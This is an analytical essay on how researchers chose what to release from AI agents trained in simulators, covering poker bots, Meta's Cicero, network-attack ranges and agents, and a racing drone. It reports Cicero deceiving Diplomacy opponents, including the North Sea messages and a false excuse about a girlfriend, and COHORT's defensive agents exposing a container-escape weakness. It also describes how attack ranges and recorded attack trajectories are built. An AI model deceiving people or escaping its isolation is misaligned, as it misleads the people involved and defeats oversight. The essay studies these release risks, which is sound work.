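The US Army was already a customer for that technology, having awarded Strategy Robot a two-year contract worth up to $10 million in August 2018, according to an article carried on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS (2019). Quartz noted that Sandholm had ended a talk on Libratus with a slide listing "war gaming" as a possible application. The Army also helped pay for the Pluribus research, and the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* calls such work extremely relevant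 to military problems.

The ban therefore covered the part of Pluribus least useful to a defence company. Code for sorting poker hands into groups has no obvious use in planning a military campaign, while a method for choosing actions against opponents with hidden information might have several. The ban did very little to prevent military use of the research, though it may have mattered to Facebook, which could say that its own contribution wasn't going to the military.

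### ReBeL and the switch to Liar's Dice

A cheat using a copy of Pluribus in an ordinary game would have had to deal with unequal stacks (the chips each player has left). In the experiments, every player began every hand with $10,000, or 100 big blinds. That is a standard amount to bring to a table, but in an ordinary game one player soon has, say, $6,300 and another $14,000. A blueprint computed for equal stacks is a strategy for a slightly different game, and recomputing it would take days.

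ReBeL removed this difficulty for two-player poker. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a simplified game in which each player holds one card from a 52-card deck. In one version, the players can't see their own cards and must tell a referee how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee looks at the real cards and acts for the players. Everyone can then work out from the referee's actions how likely each player is to hold each card.

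This second game has no hidden information, but its best strategies are the same as in the ordinary version. A position consists of the public history and 104 probabilities, one for each of the 52 cards each player might hold. A program can therefore learn to value positions, much as a chess program does, and combine those values with search. ReBeL learned its values by playing against itself with randomly varied stacks and bet sizes. During a real hand, it uses the actual stacks and bets to solve a small part of the game from the current position.

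ReBeL took at most five seconds per decision and averaged less than two seconds per hand. Over 7,500 hands, it beat Dong Kim, a leading two-player poker professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69.

Brown and colleagues name cheating at games such as poker as the most immediate risk of ReBeL. They acknowledge that superhuman poker programs already existed, but point out that these generally assume certain chip counts or bet sizes and take too long to retrain during a game. ReBeL can work out a strategy for any stack and any bet in seconds, which would give a cheat at a real table flexibility that the earlier programs generally lacked. This is an unusual use of marginal risk, which authors mostly cite to justify publishing rather than withholding.

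Brown and colleagues decided not to release their poker code, partly because it could be misused. Instead, they published the same algorithm for Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and bid on what everyone has rolled, and an opponent can challenge a bid as a bluff. Like poker, the game involves hidden information and bluffing, but people don't play it as competitively. They also chose it because the code is easier to understand and researchers can easily make the game larger or smaller.

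Other researchers can use the substitute to check that the algorithm works. The usual measure is exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win against a strategy. An unbeatable strategy has an exploitability of zero. With one six-sided die per player, ReBeL reached 0.024, compared with 0.002 for a conventional method that solves the whole game at once. The conventional method does better on small games but quickly becomes impractical on larger ones. Researchers can rerun this comparison with the public code, but they can't use it to confirm the victory over Kim.

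Releasing code for Liar's Dice instead of poker works well when a paper's main contribution is an algorithm and the harmless game poses the same problem. If the contribution had been a poker strategy, a Liar's Dice program would have been useless as evidence. The protection is only partial, because the paper describes the algorithm fully and a competent programmer could write the rules of poker for it, though they would also need a lot of computing power. Brown and colleagues used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate training data for ReBeL, whereas Pluribus had trained on a single server. The price of the hardware probably kept more people from copying ReBeL than the missing code did.

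### Poker bots before and after 2019

Online poker had a bot problem long before Pluribus. A group of former students in Siberia had a program called Neo playing in competitions around 2013 and 2014, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, which summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* (2024). The group's business, known as BF Corp., sold access to its software and at one point made $10 million a year.

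Most of the problems BF Corp. had to solve had little to do with playing well. Poker sites were using software to detect bots by 2015, so the company hired programmers to make its bots imitate human mouse movements, chat and thinking times. Its partners rented offices and recruited hundreds of real people to open accounts. The Pluribus code would have provided none of this. An organization like BF Corp. might have wanted a better strategy, but it could afford to develop one from published research. An amateur with the code would still have had to get past the sites' detectors.

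Much of the necessary research was already public in 2019. The University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group, which had solved a simpler two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, released its solver under an open-source licence, according to its *CFR+* page. A year before Pluribus, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) described a two-player version of the kind of search Pluribus used. Its agent, Modicum, reached master level with the computing power of an ordinary laptop.

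Researchers outside the original team then built strong two-player agents. *OpenHoldem* (2020) reports two that beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by a large margin. Its developers based one on DeepStack, an earlier expert-level agent, and trained the other by reinforcement learning. Thirteen months later, in *DecisionHoldem* (2022), Zhou, Bai and colleagues released the full source code of another two-player agent and complained that the lack of open code had held the field back.

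Zhou and colleagues report that DecisionHoldem beat Slumbot by more than 730 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That margin is hard to believe, because ReBeL beat Slumbot by only 45, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750, since the forced bets average three quarters of a big blind. DecisionHoldem is evidence that working code for a serious poker agent was public by 2022, but it is unclear how good the agent was.

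Rebuilding Pluribus is harder, because it plays against five opponents. Ecosyste.ms' *Pluribus* entry lists one attempt, a project to reproduce the paper's main features in Python. In *robopoker*, krukah describes a more ambitious toolkit and claims "functional parity to Pluribus". That claim is about which algorithms the software contains. Proving that it plays as well as Pluribus would take something like the original 10,000 hands against professionals.

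Programming skill is also less of an obstacle than it was. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker bots, then ran six-player tournaments between the bots. Those written by Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, did best. The bots played only one another, so the results don't show how they would do against people. Language models have since become far better at programming, and one could probably turn Brown and Sandholm's pseudocode into working software much faster than a programmer could have in 2019.

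Within three years, a commercial product offered the flexibility that had worried ReBeL's developers. Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* explains that GTO Wizard AI, a training tool released in mid-2023, lets players choose their own stack sizes and study the best strategy. Players can learn from it legitimately between games or cheat by consulting it during a hand. Some sites now compare records of what people looked up in such tools with the hands they played.

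Cheating is still a serious problem. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Kit Chellel, who reported Bloomberg's investigation, said that modern bots play better than the best professionals who have ever lived. Chellel also said that sites have little commercial incentive to remove every bot, since bots make money for them too. In January 2026, a video resurfaced that appeared to show more than 20 computers in one house running accounts on major sites. According to Card Player, these bots shared information about their private cards, an advantage Pluribus never had.

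Withholding Pluribus probably didn't delay much of this. Card Player calls today's bots descendants of the university programs, but doesn't trace any of them to a specific paper or code. The Siberian business was making its own software years earlier, and the pseudocode had been public since 2019. The decision probably did more to slow down amateurs, who would otherwise have had a free, tested program that could beat professionals, though nobody knows how many would have used it. It did hinder researchers, but only moderately, since they could still study the method, and some built their own agents.

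### Cicero's release, one component at a time

Diplomacy is a game for seven players, each controlling a European power in the years before the First World War. Winning without allies is very hard. Before every move, players negotiate in private and can promise one another anything, but no agreement is binding. They then write down their moves and all reveal them at the same time.

Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022) reported that Cicero was the first AI agent to reach human level at the full game of Diplomacy. A planning system, trained partly by self-play, uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do, and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan. The language model had 2.7 billion weights, and Meta fine-tuned it on more than 40,000 games between people. Unlike Pluribus and ReBeL, Cicero therefore didn't learn from self-play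 alone.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know it was a program. Meta AI reports that it sent an average of 130 messages a game, scored more than twice its opponents' average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. It sometimes contradicted its own plans, but The Decoder reports that nobody exposed it as a bot. Its developers think it went undetected because the games were played under time pressure and people make similar mistakes.

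Meta did not make a single decision about the release. It treated the components separately, as the project's instructions show, which survive in Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* entry. (Diplodocus is a related agent that plays without talking.)

| Component | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for training and play | Open | MIT licence, which allows any use |
| Tools for displaying games and connecting agents to a website | Open | A separate open-source licence |
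| Trained weights | Encrypted download, with a password by email | Non-commercial use only |
| Human games used for training | Not in the release | Researchers could propose a project to get access to data |
| Cicero's league games | Open, with conversations removed unless the player had agreed | None beyond the consent condition |
| Numbers behind the paper's figures | Open | Published as a separate archive |

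The training code in this release is more useful with the weights. Outsiders couldn't easily use the code alone to make their own checkpoint, because the language model had learned from human games that Meta did not release. According to the instructions, parts of the training code serve mainly as documentation without those games. With the weights, however, a well-equipped group could repeat the reinforcement learning without any human data. Meta's example command for this uses 256 GPUs.

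Meta AI said it published the code to help other researchers make progress on cooperation between people and AI, and it invited researchers to submit proposals for access to the data. It also asked people who requested the model to build on the work "responsibly". The project's instructions give no reason for the password, but Meta may have wanted to prevent misuse, to know who was using the model or to enforce the non-commercial licence.

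The obvious misuse of Cicero would be to enter it secretly in online games, as Meta had done for the experiment. The non-commercial licence is a poor defence because most people play Diplomacy online for fun, so a cheat might make no money. The weights of an earlier Diplomacy agent came with a better condition, which forbade anyone to run them as a bot on any website without permission. Cicero's users also needed a key from webDiplomacy, the site that hosted the league, to connect a program to it. The site could refuse a key whatever Meta did, although a cheat could still type in Cicero's moves and messages by hand.

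The league conversations posed a different problem because they contained other people's words. Meta removed the messages of players who had not consented, a safeguard unrelated to Cicero's capabilities. Bakhtin and colleagues did not need players' consent to publish the numbers behind their figures.

### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Meta presented Cicero as an honest player. Its website includes a video on Cicero's "use of honesty as a tactic", and the language model was meant to write messages that matched the moves Cicero was planning at the time. By Meta's account, Cicero could break a promise if it later found a better move, but it did not set out to deceive anyone.

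Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in their 2024 survey *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, had agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, which would threaten England. It then told England that it would help if anyone attacked there, and afterwards told Germany that England trusted it. In another game, Cicero was offline for some minutes and then claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

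A change of plan would explain many broken promises, but it doesn't easily explain the North Sea messages, since Cicero made the agreement with Germany first. The remark about the girlfriend is plainly false, but it seems more like a language model imitating the people it learned from than strategy. Whether any of this counts as deception depends partly on whether deception requires intent. If it only requires causing false beliefs that help the program win, Cicero deceived people at least occasionally, as human Diplomacy players do all the time.

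Park and colleagues could argue that Cicero was deceptive because Meta had published its games. If Meta had withheld all the conversations, outsiders would have had to take its word that Cicero was honest. Conversation logs can therefore be worth publishing even when the weights are not, if the people in them agree.

The dispute has less bearing on whether the weights were dangerous. Cicero's language model wrote about fleets, borders and support for attacks, guided by a planning system that worked only for Diplomacy, so a fraudster would have had to replace most of the system. General language models could already write persuasive messages on any subject, and ChatGPT came out within days of Cicero. The argument that Cicero had learned to deceive is a stronger reason to give researchers access to the model for close study than to withhold it from everyone.

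### What happened to the password

The password requirement seems to have confused people at first. In *Requesting Key for Cicero?*, a discussion on webDiplomacy's forum, one contributor said that Meta had not made the AI available to the public. Another replied that anyone could ask for a key to the model, and that they had already asked for one.

A public copy of the project's instructions now includes the password, which readers of the original had to request by email. Meta may have approved the change or stopped caring about it, so this isn't necessarily a leak. Anyone who finds that page can decrypt the files without telling Meta who they are or why they want them.

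Meta's access design made this likely. The download script required a password to decrypt the model files, and the copied instructions work for any reader, so the password evidently wasn't tied to one person. With individual accounts, Meta could have closed the account of anyone who shared access, though it couldn't have recovered files they had already downloaded. Someone also has to replace a shared password when it leaks. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, so it no longer accepts changes, and dates the last update to April 2023, less than five months after Cicero's release.

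## Network-attack simulators, from abstract graphs to working exploits

Simulators of attacks on computer networks vary much more in realism than poker simulators, which are so close to online poker that a trained agent would carry over almost intact. In some network simulators, an attack is a line in a table with a probability next to it. In others, the agent runs a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, against the actual vulnerable software. Researchers use both kinds to train attackers, called red agents, and defenders, called blue agents.

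### Attacks with no code in them

In April 2021, Microsoft published the source code of CyberBattleSim, which represents a company's network as a graph of connected machines. The simulation begins after a break-in, when the attacker already owns one machine and tries to take over others. From any machine it owns, the attacker can exploit a flaw on that machine or another one, or use stolen credentials to connect to another. Its reward depends on the value of the machines it captures, so capturing a database server earns more than capturing a test machine.

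The person who sets up the network plants the vulnerabilities. Each one has a precondition, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password or control of the machine. The precondition is a true-or-false formula about the machine's properties, for example its operating system. If $\phi_v$ is the precondition of vulnerability $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, an attempt on machine $n$ succeeds with probability

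$$P(\text{success})=\begin{cases}p_v & \text{if } \phi_v(n) \text{ is true}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If each attempt to exploit flaw $v$ succeeds with probability $p_v = 0.25$, the attacker needs four attempts on average. This probability contains no information about how to carry out the attack. The simulation can't run machine code, so when an agent "exploits" a file-sharing flaw, it only picks that flaw from a list, and the program draws a random number to decide whether the attempt succeeds.

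In one example network, the best strategy takes about 20 actions, and people need about 50 on their first attempt. The standard defender wipes and reinstalls infected machines with preset probabilities and doesn't learn.

Microsoft described the simulation's lack of realism partly as a safety measure, arguing that its "highly abstract nature prohibits direct application to real-world systems" and so protects against misuse of agents trained in it.

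This seems right for a stolen checkpoint. The attacker's policy might output the equivalent of "use remote attack 3 from machine 2 on machine 5". As with the StarCraft policy, a thief would have to supply most of what a real attack needs, in this case a working exploit for attack 3 and software that describes a real network in the simulator's format. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that public toolkits such as the Metasploit Framework can already automate attacks on known weaknesses, although they do so with little intelligence. The checkpoint would contribute a rule for what to try next, learned on a toy network.

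### From a network of size 4 to one of size 10

One of Microsoft's results seems to count against its argument. An agent trained on a network of size 4 also did very well on a network of size 10, and vice versa. An agent that had memorized a fixed sequence of actions couldn't have done this. It had to rely on features that both networks shared, such as the software on each machine. A malicious user would want a skill that carries over to unfamiliar networks.

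But the two networks had the same structure and ran in the same simulator. In both, the agent received the same kind of observation, chose from the same kinds of action, and succeeded or failed by the same formula. The result therefore shows transfer from one simulation to another. It doesn't show that the agent could read the state of a real network or act on it, and a test on a simulated network of size 1,000 wouldn't show that either.

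The word "prohibits" is harder to defend, because somebody can supply the missing parts. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) did this for defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents in a simulator that, much like CyberBattleSim, treats an attack as abstract steps, each of which makes others possible. They then tested the agents against working attacks on 37 virtual machines in Crate, a cyber range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. A translation program converted the network's security alerts into the simulator's terms and the agents' decisions into commands.

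An automated attacker had two hours to work through the network. The defender could switch a machine off or cut its connection to other parts of the network, but both actions disrupted ordinary work. One trained agent consistently kept the combined harm from attack and disruption lower than a hand-written rule that reacted to every alert, and stopped the attacker from completing its route. Five people with experience reading security logs did better than any of the programs.

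A policy from an abstract simulator can therefore work on a realistic network once someone has written the translation between the two. Translating this defender's actions took only two commands. An attacker would need a working exploit for every attack in the simulator, and those exploits are the dangerous part. Nyberg and colleagues published their network model, their data and the interface that matches network events to attack steps. This seems sensible, because the interface recognizes attacks and doesn't carry them out.

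Abstraction also protects only while the simulator stays abstract, and because CyberBattleSim's source code is public, contributors can make it as realistic as they like. Microsoft named realism as a possible improvement and invited contributors to address the lack of real network traffic. Kunz and colleagues made a harmless change by adding a defender that learns. They chose CyberBattleSim because they wanted to compare many ways of training agents, and they noted that it focuses less on transfer to real networks than the CyGIL and CybORG environments do.

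### CybORG and its two versions of every action

The defence researchers who built CybORG wanted agents to learn quickly in a simulation and then work on real systems. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) gives every action two definitions. In the simulator, an action is a rule for changing the state of the network. In the emulator, where virtual machines run real operating systems, the same action is a command, which the software often carries out through Metasploit. Someone who stole a CyberBattleSim agent would have to write a program to translate its actions into real commands, whereas CybORG includes one by design.

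The first experiment used a very small network. An attacker had to get past a gateway machine and take full control of a second machine behind it. Both machines had easily guessed passwords, and the second also had a well-known flaw. The attack took at least seven steps, and training stopped once an agent could complete it within ten. The researchers trained 21 attackers in the simulator and ran each ten times in the emulator. The attackers succeeded in 139 of 210 runs, or 66%.

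The agents varied widely around that average. Almost half succeeded every time, while four never did. Without those four, the success rate was 82%. One agent failed by not routing its attack around the firewall, probably because it had come to rely on a quirk of the simulator's observations.

A failure rate of one in three gives little protection against misuse. A company selling a security agent needs it to work reliably, but a malicious user can test all 21 checkpoints and keep the best. The better reason not to worry about these checkpoints is that the task they were good at was trivial. They chose among eight actions against weak targets, using exploits from a public toolkit.

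Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published CybORG in 2021 for the first CAGE challenge, a competition to build defensive agents. The package included red agents for competitors to test against. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* continued the series and still used CybORG as its simulator. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) note in *COHORT* that the challenges run only CybORG's simulation mode, although CybORG also supports emulation.

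Speed may be the only reason for that choice, but it also makes the competition safer, because everyone can practise against attackers that can't attack anything outside the simulator. Other projects that have both a simulated and an emulated mode could release the simulated mode openly and restrict access to the emulated one. Researchers who only want to compare algorithms would lose very little.

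### NetForge RL and what it asks of users

A real security team has to infer which machines are infected from logs, most of which record ordinary work. *Event-Driven Temporal Graph Networks for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Cyber Defense in NetForge_RL* (Jankowski, April 2026) introduced NetForge RL, an open multi-agent environment designed to reproduce this. Every event produces a text log in the format Windows uses. The software converts each log into 128 numbers, and a defender sees the average of the latest eight logs from its part of the network. Harmless events can outnumber signs of the attack by 20 to one. Actions also take different lengths of time, so a quick defender can interrupt an attack.

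Like CybORG, NetForge RL has two modes. The fast mode calculates the results of attacks and runs at about 10,000 steps a second. In the slow mode, which runs at about five steps a second, an agent's choice starts a real exploit script against a deliberately vulnerable program in a container (an isolated package of software). According to NetForge RL's *Quick Start*, a user switches from the fast mode to the slow one by changing one setting from "sim" to "real".

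Jankowski considers training agents in the slow mode impractical. At five steps a second, the 2.5 million steps used in the paper would take just under six days. That would hamper a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment ten times, but it wouldn't stop a patient group that needs one good agent. Newer methods also shorten the wait. In *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a defender trains mostly inside its own learned model of the network and uses the realistic network only to collect data. Authors therefore shouldn't rely on slow emulation to remain a safeguard for long.

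Jankowski trained defenders in the fast, simulated mode and tested them without further training in the slow mode, which runs real software in containers. Their median reward was 98,026, compared with 57,135 in the simulation. Jankowski attributes the higher reward to the attacks on the containers, which followed fixed sequences, while the simulated attacker kept learning. The test therefore shows that the defenders' skills transfer to real software when the attacks are predictable, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform against a live opponent. Seven months later, *FOE-Dreamer* still listed transfer from simulation among the field's open problems, and its own "operational network" had no real attackers or users.

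A revised version of the NetForge RL paper includes a responsible-use statement, with a claim that the release contains no exploit code and a request that users not connect it to production networks, which organizations use for their daily work. Readers can check the claim against the repository. It seems inconsistent with the April description of a mode that runs real exploit scripts, unless users have to get those scripts elsewhere or the design has changed.

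The request about production networks depends on the user's cooperation, and a criminal would ignore it. It is still worth making because it could prevent an accident. For example, a student about to test a trained attacker on the university's network might well read the warning and stop. Neither part of the statement limits what people can train in the fast mode, where attackers learn alongside defenders.

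### RangeFactory's working attacks

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires real attacks, which were previously an optional mode. In each of its 1,148 cyber ranges, an attacker has to break into three machines in turn, each reachable only from the one before. The vulnerabilities are real, publicly known flaws in 113 software products.

AI agents did almost all of the construction:

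1. They attacked 257 vulnerable programs from public collections, one at a time, and recorded what each successful attack gave them, such as the ability to read files or run commands. This worked for 239 of the programs.
2. A program looked for attacks that could follow one another. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files, for example, can't come before an attack that has to run commands from the captured machine. The program examined 23,789 combinations and kept 1,840.
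3. Other agents set up each remaining network and tried to attack it from beginning to end. They succeeded in 1,148 of them, which amount to 287 different chains of attacks, each in networks of four sizes.

Anyone could already find each of these flaws separately, so the marginal risk comes from RangeFactory's tested combinations of flaws, its quick way to make more of them, and its recordings of complete attacks. Each accepted range took about 26 minutes of computing time, including time spent on rejected ranges but not the initial work on individual flaws.

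The researchers then tested four language models as attackers, with up to an hour and 300 turns for each range. The results below are for runs in which the model was told which flaw each target had but was given no working attack code.

| Model | Reached the first target | Reached all three | Stalled after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
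| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The last column is a share of the runs that reached the first target. Jiang and colleagues emphasize this gap, which is a weakness in the models. But for deciding what to release, it matters at least as much that more than half of the successful break-ins led to a completed attack for every model.

Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the ranges when it had more information about the targets, but 15.4% when it knew only the entry address and the goal. Success rates were about ten percentage points lower on larger networks. The ranges are simpler than most companies' networks, since every chain is a straight line of three steps and none includes the systems that large organizations use to manage Windows accounts.

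These figures also become outdated quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, even though material about cyberattacks was removed from its training.

The most sensitive product is probably a set of 5,541 recorded attacks, which Jiang and colleagues call trajectories. Each contains the task, everything the agent did with its tools, and labels showing how far it got. Agents with step-by-step guides produced 1,148 of them while building the ranges, and Kimi K3 produced the rest without guides. About half reached the final target.

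Others might use these logs to imitate an agent that breaks into networks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest using them to train future attacker agents. They didn't train one, so nobody knows yet how much the logs would help. But the logs show long tasks from start to finish, so training on them may help more than training on the hacking puzzles that barely improved gpt-oss.

### What RangeFactory and COHORT hold back

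*RangeFactory*'s impact statement separates the evaluation materials from the attack materials, which outsiders can get only under a controlled policy for research use. An appendix gives more detail.

| Material | Rule |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the ranges and evaluation data | Shared, without the secrets that the scoring program uses |
| Exploit guides, attack code and raw trajectories | Security review first, then possible redaction or withholding |
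| Raw logs and complete packages of attack code | Left out if they contain sensitive operational details |
| Data formats, algorithms and test procedures | Printed in the paper |

Keeping the scoring secrets private mainly protects the test, since an agent that knew them could fake a success. The rule on guides, code and trajectories is the safeguard against misuse. It is unusually specific for a simulation study, but it leaves open who does the review, what they look for and how a researcher qualifies, so an outsider can't predict whether a request will succeed.

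Someone could get around the rule by repeating the work, because the paper describes the method in detail and the vulnerable programs came from public collections. Replacing the recordings would also mean repeating about 4,600 unguided attacks. At around 45 minutes each, which is typical for Kimi K3, they would take some 3,400 hours of running time. A well-funded group could finish in days by using many machines. An amateur probably couldn't afford it, so withholding the recordings should deter more people than withholding only Pluribus's strategy would have, since that strategy costs little to recompute.

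Frydman and colleagues made nearly the opposite choices in COHORT, a team of language-model agents that defends a network against a previously observed attack. One agent proposes a countermeasure, another translates it into commands for real firewall, switch or router software, and a third criticizes the result. The system then repeats the original attack on an emulated network to test whether the countermeasure helps. COHORT disrupted the attack and kept the network connected in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools.

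The public release includes scripts for four attacks, among them ransomware and data theft. It also includes the agents' instructions, the network layouts and the conversation logs, but not the code for the defensive agents or for automating the emulator. Frydman and colleagues write that this code "cannot be placed in the public domain", but that the organizations involved will consider requests sent to the corresponding author.

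The published attack scripts are less useful than the withheld defence, and releasing them adds little risk. They run on Caldera, a public tool for imitating known attackers, and one is adapted from a script that was already public. Each attack also starts with the attacker inside the network with a valid password, and then follows a fixed list of steps.

The researchers may have withheld the code for commercial reasons, since some of them work for the technology company Fujitsu. The restriction probably won't keep the system private for long, because the instructions and logs are public and the agents run on a public framework.

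### The case for training attackers and releasing defenders

In February 2026, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that security researchers should build the best attacking agents they can, restrict access to them, and release only the resulting defensive agents.

Their argument starts with costs. A sophisticated attack used to take so much skilled work that criminals reserved it for valuable targets. Suppose that an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $V$. Attacking is profitable on average when

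$$pV > c$$

If each attack attempt costs $2 with an AI agent, an attacker who succeeds once in 500 tries makes money whenever a success brings in more than $1,000. An agent can therefore be dangerous even if it fails nearly every time, and small organizations that were never worth a skilled attacker's time become targets.

Zhuo and colleagues also argue that developers' usual safeguards, such as trained refusals and filtered training data, won't stop an attacker who controls a model's weights. If criminals will have these agents anyway, defenders need equally good ones to find flaws first.

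Under the proposal, developers would test every version of the attacking agents on standard measures of hacking ability and assign it to a release tier, which determines where it may run. The agents would operate only in audited cyber ranges, cut off from the public internet, with tamper-evident logs of everything they do. Developers would then use what these agents discover to train separate defensive agents that detect flaws, find their causes and repair them, and would release only the defensive agents to the public.

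Unlike GPT-2's staged release, this one would never end with publication of the strongest model.

### Objections to the proposal

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objections that AI agents are too unreliable for criminals to adopt widely and that AI progress will stall. They reply that criminals have often used imperfect tools once those became cheap, and that basing security on a slowdown would be reckless. Both objections were already weak when the paper was written. It cites a 2025 Anthropic report on a spying campaign that AI had helped to run, and the RangeFactory results came six months later.

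A harder problem is keeping the attacking agents secure. Zhuo and colleagues criticize existing safeguards because models with restricted access can leak, or be copied or rebuilt by others. The same could happen to their own attacking agents. Weights that never leave one audited facility are easier to protect than weights on the computers of several hundred approved users, so the proposal isn't self-defeating. But the facility would hold something that criminals and governments would badly want to steal. The researchers concede that making sure only responsible people use such agents would be a significant challenge.

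It is also unclear how cleanly anyone can separate defence from attack. An agent has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and a public agent that is good at finding flaws will find them in other people's software too. Zhuo and colleagues want to pass on regression tests to defenders, among other things. These tests check that a flaw is gone, often by trying to trigger it, so they can also show an attacker how to exploit any copy of the software that hasn't been updated.

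Many copies will stay that way. Zhuo and colleagues worry most about old and barely maintained systems, which are the least likely to receive a fix, however quickly an agent writes it. A company with a good security team would benefit from the proposal more than a small clinic with a forgotten server.

Defensive agents can also behave in ways their developers didn't intend. During a routine run, *COHORT*'s agents revealed a known weakness that can let a program escape from its container. Frydman and colleagues concluded that such a system needs strict isolation and that people should review its changes.

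The separation is clearest for a defender with very few actions, like the one Nyberg and colleagues tested. It can only disconnect machines or switch them off, so it would not help anyone break into a network. Its main danger is that it reacts to false alarms, which all the automated defenders in that study handled worse than people did. An intruder might even set off alarms deliberately so that the defender shuts the network down, and restricting access to attacking agents does not reduce that risk.

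Kunz and colleagues found that a defender coped better with sophisticated attackers if it had trained alongside one. A developer who wants a good defender may therefore need an environment in which attackers can also learn. If the developer publishes the defender and the environment, anyone can train a new attacker, and can even train it against the defender that companies are using. This hardly matters in CyberBattleSim, where the attacks contain no code, but in an environment with working exploits it would defeat the purpose of withholding the original attacker.

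A rule that allows only defensive agents to be public would therefore have to restrict realistic training environments too. Outsiders would then find it harder to check how good the released defenders are. The CAGE challenges distribute attackers to make such checks possible. The developer could instead host the environment and let others submit defenders for testing, but this would be less convenient than a download, and outsiders would have to trust the host to use strong attackers.

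## Drone and air-combat simulators whose policies can fly real aircraft

An agent trained in a network-attack simulator usually needs extra software before it can act on a real network. Drone researchers tend to write the equivalent software themselves, because they train policies in simulation in order to fly them on real machines. Simulation is only one stage of their work, so the fact that a release is a simulator is no reason to think it is harmless.

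### How Swift learned to race

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) introduced Swift, a racing drone developed at the University of Zurich and Intel Labs. The small quadcopter flies through a course of seven square gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Drones of this kind can exceed 100 km/h.

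A perception system first works out where the drone is from the camera, the motion sensors and a map of the track. The policy then receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and four for its previous command. It returns four numbers, the total thrust and the speed of rotation about each of three axes. With two hidden layers of 128 nodes, the network has

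$$(31\times128+128)+(128\times128+128)+(128\times4+4)=21{,}124$$

weights. That is fewer than the StarCraft policy for three marines has, so the size of a checkpoint is a poor guide to what it can control.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\lambda_1\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)+\lambda_2\,e^{\lambda_3\delta_t^4}+r_t^{\text{cmd}}-r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate and $\delta_t$ is the angle between that point and the direction of the camera. The first term pays for progress and the second for keeping the gate in view. The third favours smooth commands. The last is 5 if the drone crashes, which also ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula refers to an opponent. Swift learned alone and doesn't know when it is racing someone, so it is a single-agent system, but it is the clearest case of simulation researchers withholding code for a physical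 machine.

Training took 50 minutes on one workstation. It used 100 simulated drones in parallel and 100 million steps, equivalent to 23 days of flight, according to Michigan Public (2023).

### Fifty seconds of real flight

A policy trained only this way performs poorly on a real drone. The simulator's aerodynamics are slightly wrong, and a real camera gives a much less reliable estimate of position than a simulator does. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected both errors with a small amount of real data:

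1. They flew the simulation-trained policy around the physical track for about 50 seconds, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position.
2. They compared those recordings with the onboard estimates. The estimates drifted in ways that were partly random, so the team fitted a statistical model that could generate new, similar drift.
3. They also compared real with simulated accelerations. These errors were mostly repeatable, so a simple lookup was enough to predict them.
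4. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The lookup finds the five recorded moments most similar to the current one. In the standard form of the method, it averages their errors:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=a_{\text{simulated}}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the difference between the real and simulated acceleration at recorded moment $i$.

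Those 50 seconds made a large difference. In simulated tests with realistic errors in perception or aerodynamics, none of three alternative methods, including a policy trained without the corrections, completed a single lap. Swift finished in every setting. The alternatives improved when they also had access to the real data, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

Three human champions then practised on the track for a week and raced against Swift. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second. Fifteen wins in 25 races are too few to show that Swift was the better racer, but they do show that it could compete with champions. Swift lost four races by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

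### What the Swift team withheld

The team withheld the full source code "to safeguard against potential misuse". They published pseudocode for the training process and the algorithms, motion-capture recordings of the races, and the code for analysing them. They didn't specify what misuse they meant.

A stolen copy of the trained Swift system would be of limited use. It recognizes racing gates and needs a map of their positions, so it couldn't follow a person or find its way through an unfamiliar building. It can also fail if the lighting changes, and it wasn't trained to recover from a crash.

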